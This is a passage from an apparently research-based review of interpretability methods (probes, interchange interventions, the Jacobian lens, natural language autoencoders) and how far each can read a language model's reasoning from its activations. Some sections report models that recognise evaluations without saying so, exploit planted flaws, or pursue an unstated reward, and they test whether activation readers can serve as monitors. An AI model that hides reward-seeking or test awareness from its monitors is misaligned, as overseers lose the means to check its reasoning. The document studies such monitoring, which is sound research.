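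These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. Apart from random noise, XOR has four possible inputs and only sixteen pairs of base and source, so an incorrect explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding operations beyond four did not reduce it significantly further. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in large models should have to show why.

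Preferring the simplest explanation helps only a little. It can rule out an alignment that includes idle neurons, but the 159 alignments already met such a condition. In these experiments, simplicity never singled out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out, neither of which interchange accuracy requires.

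It also helps to check that rival algorithms fail. In the layer that holds three separate digits, a researcher can replace the 3 alone with a 6, and the model prints 12. If the model had already replaced the first two digits with their sum, no direction would let the researcher change the 3 alone. Evidence that a layer holds an intermediate sum is therefore much stronger if swapping the sum works and swapping single digits does not.

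Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If people want an explanation only to predict and control a model, several may serve equally well. Accepting several is reasonable for control, but two algorithms that add the digits in different orders give different records of the reasoning.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how swapping a single direction can activate a normally inactive pathway, as in Grant and colleagues' example of the two classes. They combine two perpendicular directions. One is disconnected: it differs between the base and source runs, but no later layer reads it. The other is dormant: later layers would respond to it, but it has the same value in both runs. The misleading direction lies halfway between them:

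v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Suppose a model stores the intermediate sum along the disconnected direction and prints a memorised answer. The value along the dormant direction is always 0, but the later layers would double any other value and add it to the answer. The state, written as (disconnected, dormant), is (7, 0) in the base run and (8, 0) in the source run. Swapping along v moves the base state to (7.5, 0.5). The later layers then double the 0.5, add the resulting 1 to the memorised 9 and print 10.

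Every other source also gives the predicted answer. An intermediate sum of 13, for example, would give 15. Interchange accuracy is therefore 100 per cent, although the model never uses its 7. The state appears both to follow the premises and to determine the answer, but the first effect comes from the disconnected direction and the second from the dormant one, and neither direction produces both.

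Copying the entire state reveals this, because it changes (7, 0) to (8, 0), which leaves the dormant direction at 0 and the answer at 9. Testing on new problems doesn't reveal it, and restricting the map to linear functions doesn't prevent it, because the misleading direction is linear.

Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in a language model. In the name-choosing task, DAS identified a direction in a feedforward layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in feedforward layers between two communicating parts of a network. Many directions in these layers' hidden activations have no effect on the layers' output, and any of them could be the disconnected component.

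They also consider that both directions may really carry the variable, with effects that normally cancel, but think this is unlikely across so many layers. This may not matter much for a record of reasoning, because content whose effect always cancels has no influence on the answer.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues dispute that the pathway in such cases is dormant. According to Méloux and colleagues, they also argue that the directions DAS finds remain useful because they allow people to predict and manipulate the model. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the final version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which suggests that the dispute is more about interpretation than about the measurements. The argument from usefulness is sound for steering a model, but it does not help explain how the model reached its answer when nobody intervened.

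Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, have since systematically compared intervening on learned directions with copying the whole state. In one example, a small Qwen model judged whether a movie review was positive or negative. Copying the whole state at one verb in layer 10 moved its answer from positive towards negative 9 per cent as far as switching the entire review did. Intervening on a single direction that DAS had learned at the same place moved it 86 per cent as far. Across six small models and dozens of tasks, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places.

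Changing part of the state can have a larger effect than changing the whole only if the rest of the state moves the answer in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the usual DAS training favours such parts because it keeps rewarding a larger effect. Just before the output, the learned directions typically moved the answer between 1.64 and 3 times as far as switching the whole input did, depending on the model. When they instead trained the directions to match the effect of switching the input, the typical error was 3 per cent. The excess remained on new examples of the same kind, but often disappeared on new examples with a different sentence structure.

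Interchange accuracy can miss this excess because it measures only whether the model's top answer is the predicted one. If the choice is between "great" and "terrible", an intervention that is three times too strong still counts as a success. In the addition problem, the same excess would make the model output 12 instead of 10, so tasks with many possible answers make the test more demanding.

The illusion seems to be widespread but often weak. At 4,300 of the places that Tanyel and Ayvaz examined, the learned direction changed the answer even though copying the whole state did not significantly change it in the expected way. The median change was 4 per cent of the effect of switching the input, but at one in ten of these places it was more than 43 per cent.

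DAS can also find directions that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues found one for the position of the names. It lies in the residual stream, where they consider the illusion less likely. They confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism instead of relying only on the changed answer.

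## Translating activations into words

Probes and interchange interventions require a researcher to guess beforehand what an activation holds. Lenses and verbalizers don't, because a lens scores every word in the vocabulary and a verbalizer writes whole sentences. Their output is in ordinary language, which makes it much easier to believe than a probe's, so it matters what standard each decoder has had to meet.

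### The Jacobian lens

A network normally scores tokens by multiplying the last layer's activation by a fixed matrix U. The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies U to an activation from an earlier layer. This works if the earlier layer stores words in the same directions as the last one, which is roughly true near the end of the network but less so further back. The tuned lens corrects for the difference by training a linear map for each layer to match the model's eventual output. Like the training loss on Ouro's loops, this rewards the map for showing the 9 early but not for showing the 7.

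Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead to the output. Their own Jacobian lens, published in July, relies on causal effects instead. For an activation at layer ℓ, they calculate how a very small change to it would alter the last layer's activations, at the same position and at all later ones. Mathematicians call the matrix of these rates of change a Jacobian. The researchers average it over positions and a thousand prompts:

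J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, ℓ), over prompts and all positions t and t′ ≥ t

The lens then uses this one matrix as a substitute for all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm is the network's usual normalisation step. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, the result is the logit lens. A high score for "spider" means that, on average over many contexts, the activation would make the model more likely to write "spider" now or later. Averaging helps separate this general tendency from effects that depend on how the model uses the concept in a particular prompt. For example, in a question about legs, the same activation also makes the model more likely to write "8".

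The average captures limited information. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the lens mathematically and conclude that its readings are effectively predictions of a few concepts over a short horizon. They propose a modified lens that finds correct intermediate concepts more often. Barez and colleagues note that the readings are also single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no separate entry. A list of words also lacks the structure that Chalmers wanted from a thought log, so a "7" on its own remains ambiguous.

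Each token has its own direction at each layer, which Gurnee and colleagues call its lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some mixture of lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the closest such point to it. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this component never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations. The readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network and became predictions of the next token in the last few layers.

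Variance measures how much a component changes, not how much later layers depend on it, so a lens that captures a tenth of the variance might still capture most of what affects the answer. The researchers had to intervene on the activations to test whether it did.

### Swapping one word for another

They used a form of interchange intervention that needs no second prompt. To replace "soccer" with "rugby", they measured how strongly the activation pointed along each of the two lens vectors, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's list just before the answer, but after the swap the model answered "Rugby".

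This result is close to guaranteed, because the researchers chose the lens vectors for their effect on the model's words. They then took up the harder question of whether the J-space has a special role or any direction that encodes rugby would work as well. They built a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept. They split each vector into parts inside and outside the J-space and swapped each part separately. They did the same with vectors for the unstated middle step of two-step questions.

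| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the model's top five reports (%) | New answer ranked first on two-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| Part inside the J-space | 59 | 61 |
| Part outside the J-space | 5 | 28 |
| Part outside, with the J-space held at its original values | 0 | 6 |

The part outside the J-space carried about 93 per cent of a concept's variance in the first experiment, yet swapping it rarely changed the report. But the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, which amplified the part inside almost four times as much as the part outside. The 59 per cent therefore shows that the J-space directions are effective for their size, but not how much they contribute at their natural strength.

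The two-step questions are more relevant to reasoning because the word that the researchers swapped appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider before it can answer "8". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered "6". In a set of 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is counterfactual sensitivity in the sense of the second condition. Unlike in distributed alignment search, the researchers did not train the state to produce the predicted answers.

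Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping "8" for "6". The two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth if the lens vector for "spider" already contained some of the "8" and swapping in "ant" simply brought some of the "6" with it.

The lens can also show several steps in order. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. About 71 per cent of the way through the network, 21 reached the top of the list, then 42 a little later and 49 in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the computation depended on those values at about those depths.

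The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in sixteen kinds of sentence, such as "the capital of France is". The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best. Number words worked worst, either because the model handles small integers outside the J-space or because its internal code for them doesn't line up with the lens vectors for the corresponding tokens. A researcher could therefore conclude very little from a failed swap on the 7 in the addition problem.

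### Words on the list that do no work

A reading can be accurate but irrelevant to the answer. The clearest case comes from an experiment with eight short passages whose language was evident but never named. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's readings about equally often whether the model had to name the language of a Spanish passage, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text, or spot a sentence in another language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations, the model named French as the language and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an intruding French sentence. A supervisor with only the readings could not have told which answers depended on the word "Spanish".

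The lens can also miss content that the model is using, so an empty reading is no evidence that the model isn't using it. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping one number's lens vector for another's did not move the line breaks. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46". This time numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and a swap that replaced forties with sixties changed the answer to "65".

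Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which goes through the J-space, and routine processing, which doesn't. To support this interpretation, they removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to write. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice tests or sentiment classification. Performance on grade-school math fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which suggests that written steps can replace some of the content the model would otherwise carry in its activations. The division is partly a matter of definition, though, because the researchers suggest defining an automatic task as one that doesn't depend on the J-space.

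Interpreting a reading also requires deciding which words count. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested the lens on a model built to recognise evaluations without saying so. It measured the chance that a random positive case would score higher than a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. The median over four benchmarks was 0.531 with a readout taken from Anthropic's work and 0.717 with a longer word list. The lens was the same both times, so the first result alone would have understated what it could detect.

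### From activation to sentence and back

Verbalizers are not restricted to single words. One kind, the activation oracle, is a language model that takes an activation and a question about it, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Developers train it on activations for which they already know the answers, usually from the text that produced them. However, the question itself gives the oracle a hint. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to ten per cent. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about making brand names memorable.

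Their main proposal, the natural language autoencoder, requires neither questions nor labelled answers. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of the embedding of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only z and outputs a vector ĥ, its estimate of the original activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

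loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The developers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The rationale is that a description must contain much of the activation's information if another network can rebuild the activation from it.

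The loss does not require z to be true, or even to be English. In early experiments, some autoencoders drifted into garbled text while their scores went up. The developers prevented this by first training the verbalizer to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a given text. During the main training, they also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. The descriptions are fluent because of these two measures, so their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

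Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor to test some descriptions causally. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They scaled the difference between the two vectors and added it to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", but some completions were garbled.

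A success rate of one half is encouraging, but two details weaken the result. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might only have made that word more likely. Also, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 did not change when the researchers replaced the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text instead of adding a vector to it. The same replacement worked in the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan, so the choice of layer may explain the failure in Opus 4.6.

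Another experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and added the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not contain the answer, so it must have changed something that the model used to choose. But the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the experiment did not replicate on Anthropic's public service.

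In the case most relevant to a record of reasoning, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without comment. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and was relying on that value. This is a claim about which content produced the answer, the kind of link that Chalmers's reason logging would record. The researchers checked it with an attribution graph, a separate method that estimates how much internal features contributed to an output. The graph showed that the precomputed answer contributed more than the tool's.

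### Confabulation

These descriptions also contain many false claims. The descriptions for the couplet included lines of verse that were not in the prompt. A verbalizer given a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this confabulation. They found that broad claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading for repeated themes and checking them by other means.

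They expected training to reduce confabulation, but the rate stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that the confabulation rate rose as reconstruction improved. The paper also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. A judge model with access to the source text rated between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the descriptions as unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three incorrect names.

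Those percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation. The judge compared claims with the text, so a true claim about what the model expected to come next could count as unsupported. Invented names are plainly errors, but the descriptions were still informative. A second judge, given only the description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

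### Identifying a state without describing it

A text can therefore identify an activation precisely while getting much of its content wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether the text identifies the activation. They imagine describing a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning the words may be enough to identify the state. A false explanation of what the state does would then score just as well as a true one if it led to the same reconstructed vector.

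For the addition problem, a verbalizer might write that an activation holds the digits 3, 4 and 2 and a partial sum of 7, which the model is about to add to the 2. Suppose someone changes the last clause to say that the model is about to ignore the 7 and use a memorised answer. The reconstruction score could stay the same, because the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the numbers alone. Even a perfect copy of the activation would not show what later layers will do with it, since that depends on the layers themselves. The score therefore does not directly check whether the model adds in two steps or computes the partial sum but uses a memorised answer instead.

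Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give a geometric example, in which an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point east, west, north or south. A description that says "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to output a single vector, and the average of east and west is zero, so it can do no better than it could with no description. In general, if μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest possible loss for vectors of length 1 is

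2 − 2‖μ‖

This equals 2 both with the description and without it.

There is some evidence on the other side. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that these were all claims about the input text, and that deleting related false claims did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. This is what we would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right vector and true claims tend to be closest. This reading seems right, and the developers themselves consider the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

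Denamganaï (2026) tested the distinction directly in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a released autoencoder for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Using 40 conversations, he scored each description by how closely the reconstructor could recreate the original activation from it. Each activation's own description scored higher than the descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model alter a single claim in the description, such as changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than the altered version only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

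The score was more sensitive to a change in wording than to a change in fact. Altering one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Substituting the description of another activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

The 60.2 per cent figure comes from only 35 conversations and depends on Denamganaï's stated assumption that the verbalizer's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found 92.6 per cent of claims unsupported or contradicted in a released autoencoder for a Qwen model of the same size. If the original claims in Denamganaï's test were also often false, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and neither choice would have been correct. The result would then be less conclusive about the score, but it would give little more reason to trust the descriptions.

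Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims the reconstruction depends on by reversing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from another released Qwen autoencoder. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of them. This is a lower bound, because the method is not very sensitive. A related test detected only 28 per cent of the topics that the activations were known to encode. Probes on the same activations also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject, so the activations probably didn't contain many of the details for the verbalizer to report.

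In small artificial settings where he knew the truth exactly, Dingeto also found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried real information because the reconstructor had learned what it stood for. A separately trained reconstructor did not depend on that wording. Larger autoencoders have so far shown little sign of such codes. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, paraphrasing or translating the descriptions barely affected reconstruction. In Denamganaï's tests, a rewrite by another model typically harmed reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as much as substituting the description of a different activation, although one rewrite in twenty harmed it more than 25 per cent as much.

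### The verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer's description may be true without coming from the activation. A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, and activations often contain enough of the prompt for it to answer a question from the prompt alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a standard benchmark of facts, such as the currency of a named country. A Llama model given the prompt and the question but no activation was right 64 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a trained verbalizer that had the activations. An untrained verbalizer was right 38 per cent of the time. Success on this benchmark is therefore not evidence of anything specific to the model under study, much as a probe's success is weak evidence if the input already reveals the answer.

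Li and colleagues then separated what the target model knew from what the verbalizer knew. They shuffled facts about invented people so that a person's name no longer hinted at, say, their country, and taught the shuffled facts to the target. Verbalizers that read the target's activations did poorly on these facts, but did better when marked against the original ones. The target had not learned the original facts, so the verbalizers were evidently reporting their own guesses based on the names.

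A further experiment reversed the roles, so that the verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the target had not. A faithful verbalizer should therefore have had nothing to report. The trained verbalizer gave the "right" answer 27 per cent of the time on average, slightly more than the 24 per cent it scored when the target did know the facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain part of both figures, but the comparison shows no sign that the activations helped.

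These were older verbalizers, trained to answer questions or not trained at all, so the numbers may not carry over to natural language autoencoders. But an autoencoder's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and shares its knowledge, which makes it harder to tell whether a claim came from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit flaws described in a fictitious Oxford study. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, although its own training text never mentioned it. The name could have come from the weights the verbalizer copied. That would still show that the target had learned about the study, but not that it was using this knowledge at that moment. Autoencoders trained at a later layer did not mention the flaws' source, which is some evidence that the activation played a part.

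### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described an older form of this worry in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal state could contain the fact that the diamond is gone, even though the predicted footage looks normal. The developers therefore train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from that internal state.

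The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer. In all of these cases, a reporter that translates the information in the system's activations gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe, so training can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the person is deceived, which is when the developers need the reporter most.

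Natural language autoencoders avoid human labels in their main training, but they can still learn an outside observer's interpretation instead of the truth. Their verbalizers start by imitating what Claude imagined a model would think on reading a text, which is close to what such an observer would believe. Training them to produce descriptions from which the activation can be reconstructed could in principle correct this. But the observer's interpretation may also identify the activation well enough that there is little pressure to replace it. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, truths determined by the activation, and truths about the whole computation, such as what the model intends. Researchers can check only the first kind against a transcript, and his own test covers only that kind.

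Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this for one belief, the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They made prompts more realistic, compared tests with ordinary use, and pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing. References to testing in the descriptions rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference, but point out that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would have behaved the same way.

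### Proposed remedies

Lek and colleagues' version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy leaves both east and north plausible, the description "east or west" now helps, because it rules out north. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of confabulation. But its training still rewards any wording that helps predict the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that unsupported wording may help. Denamganaï instead proposes adding a training term that rewards descriptions for separating true accounts from false alternatives. This brings back the problem of the reporter, because someone has to know the truth to supply the true accounts.

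Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that chosen content stays easy to read. His method, RECAP, adds simple linear predictors of that content to the model's training. In the artificial settings, new verbalizers then stated the content correctly and the private codes disappeared. On the small model Pythia-160M, the verbalizer only partly conveyed the content, but a separate probe could distinguish its true claims from its false ones, even when an adversary rewrote the descriptions to be false while keeping the reconstruction score high. Developers have to choose the content in advance and know the right values for it, so the method gives up verbalizers' main advantage over probes.

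Šekrst and Geld propose checking each explanatory claim without changing the training. A researcher would edit the claim, as in the rabbit experiment, and pass both versions through the reconstructor. If the two vectors are the same, the score did not support the claim, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts. The vectors could quite possibly be the same for the claim that the model is about to add the 7 to the 2, and the researcher would then need an ordinary interchange intervention on the 7.

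## How the three tests come apart

A state can pass one of the three tests and fail another. Nobody knows for certain which steps produced a trained network's answer, so we begin with four versions of the addition network whose workings we stipulate. Each version stores numbers in slots. A slot is a group of 19 coordinates in an activation, one for each number from 0 to 18. The coordinate for the stored number is 1, and the rest are 0. A researcher erases a slot by setting all 19 coordinates to 0.

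### Four addition networks

Version 1 writes the intermediate sum m in a slot but computes the answer directly from the three digits. A probe can read the 7 in the slot, but the model prints 9 whether the researcher erases the slot, replaces the 7 with an 8 or leaves it alone.

Version 2 writes the sum in two slots. Its later layers use the second slot only if the first is empty. Erasing the first slot therefore doesn't change the output, but putting an 8 in it makes the model print 10.

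Version 3 splits the sum between two slots, much as cryptographers split a secret between two people. It takes a number k from an unrelated part of the prompt, such as a page number. It writes k in one slot and

(m + k) mod 19

in the other, where "mod 19" means the remainder after division by 19. Later layers subtract k to recover m, then add the third digit. If k is 15, the second slot holds 3, because 7 + 15 = 22. Suppose k is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 18. Then the second slot is also equally likely to hold any number, whatever the sum is. Each slot alone carries 0 bits of information about the sum, and the two together carry all 4.03. Erasing either slot ruins the answer.

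Version 4 was trained only on problems where a = b, and it learned to write 2a in its slot. On those problems 2a equals a + b, so the state passes every test. Given 3, 4 and 2, the model writes 6 in the slot instead of 7 and prints 8 instead of 9.

| Network and state | Decodable content | Causal necessity | Causal sufficiency | Counterfactual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: the idle sum | Yes | No | No | No |
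| Version 2: the first copy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Version 3: either slot alone | No | Yes | No | No |
| Version 3: both slots together | Only with a nonlinear decoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version 4: problems with a = b | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version 4: all problems | In part | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these results depend on how the researcher runs the test. If the researcher replaces the first copy in Version 2 with a sum from another problem instead of erasing it, the answer changes and the copy looks necessary. Erasing a value can also change the answer when replacing it doesn't. Suppose the later layers of Version 1 printed nothing whenever the slot was empty, but ignored which number it held. The 7 would then be decodable, and erasing it would break the answer, but replacing it with an 8 would still give 9. So decodable content and causal necessity together don't guarantee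 counterfactual sensitivity.

In Version 3, the result of the interchange test depends on the choice of prompts. If a researcher copies only the second slot from a problem with a random page number, the model gives the predicted answer one time in 19. But a careful researcher might keep the page number the same in every prompt, to make the problems as alike as possible. The second slot then passes the test every time, and a probe can read the sum from it.

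Counterfactual sensitivity implies that some decoder can recover the sum, because its first condition requires the state to follow a + b, but the researcher's own decoder may not be able to. A linear probe can't recover anything about the sum even from both slots of Version 3, for the same reason that it could not tell from two separate digits whether their sum was odd. Yet copying both slots from a problem whose sum is 8 gives 10, as predicted.

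### Content that seems idle

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probing with patching in a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and processes them like tokens. The 12-layer model learned to count up to ten black shapes perfectly. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches and supplies the answer.

In the final layers, linear probes recovered the count from patches containing a shape with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those patches between images with different counts no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token reached about 90 per cent accuracy in the middle layers, but copying the token between images affected the answer only in the final layers. The researchers found the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images.

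The late patches look like the idle sum in Version 1, which is unsurprising given the architecture. A patch can affect the answer only through CLS, so whatever it holds after the last exchange of information must be idle. The CLS result has a different explanation. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, attention may still be writing the count into CLS, which would overwrite whatever a researcher put there.

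A language model can also hold a correct value while printing a wrong one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assigned one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with 256 tokens of filler after each, and then asked for KEY1. The model was right 20 per cent of the time. When it wrongly printed another of the roughly 50 candidate words, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct word 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. The probe's accuracy on these errors fell to 39.0 per cent with 512 tokens of filler. In a harder task, where the prompt kept reassigning the same key and asked for its first value, it was 35.4 per cent with 256 tokens and 12.4 per cent with 512.

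Karim and colleagues' description of the value as present but not used may be too strong, because the model computes its scores for all words from the same last-layer activation. In a similar run, the correct word scored on average only 1.81 below the best wrong candidate, which makes it about a sixth as probable. The stored value may well have raised the correct word's score, but not enough. To show that the value was unused, the researchers would have had to remove what the probe found and check that the scores stayed the same.

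They also propose a measure of how much of its information a model uses, which they call routing efficiency:

I(answer; correct value) / I(state; correct value)

The denominator is at its maximum in any network that gives different prompts different activations, so in such a network the ratio depends only on the model's answers. Pimentel and colleagues identified the same problem in probing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report what seems to be a more extreme case in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They studied models trained on both images and text as the models solved text-only problems. In one task, the model follows directions such as "take three steps forward" and has to decide whether they lead back to the start. A probe on Emu3 predicted whether the endpoint was ahead of the start or behind it with 90.4 per cent accuracy, compared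 with 67 per cent for always guessing the more common label. Emu3 itself answered only 12 to 18 per cent of the same problems correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model contained the information but failed to use it.

However, this probe worked best at the embedding layer, before the model had done much computation. Deciding whether the endpoint is ahead or behind mostly requires adding the forward steps and subtracting the backward ones, so the probe itself may have done the arithmetic. The questions also have yes-or-no answers, so a score so far below one half suggests that Emu3 often failed to answer in the expected form.

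### Two patterns in multimodal models

The interventions by Zhang and colleagues are more informative than the Emu3 result. For each model, they computed the direction separating its average text activation from its average visual activation, then removed that direction while the model worked on text. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation problems by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on Boolean logic problems by 5.6.

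A probe on Chameleon's full activation could perfectly distinguish the two kinds of problem at all 32 layers, because the two kinds use different words. Removing the direction at layer 20 had no noticeable effect. Probe accuracy therefore did not show which layers mattered.

BAGEL, which has separate routes for understanding and generating images, showed a different pattern. At layer 27, a probe along the direction for the understanding route distinguished the two kinds of problem 72.9 per cent of the time, clearly better than probes along random directions. But removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing 16 directions instead of one lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial problems and 32.3 points on the control logic problems. The model evidently relied on something in those directions, so this is not a clear case of idle content. The spatial information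 was mixed with information the model needed for other tasks.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the features a truth probe weighted most were largely different from those that most affected the model's answers. The probe separated true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activation into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both rankings. They then removed various sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped.

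| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation strength | 17.6 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 |

The paper's title suggests a sharper split than these numbers show. The probe direction clearly affected the model's answers, but the features most aligned with it had a weak effect, partly because alignment doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active. Features chosen by both alignment and activation strength had nearly the same effect as removing the whole direction. The experiment therefore shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter, which is a narrower result than the idle sum in Version 1.

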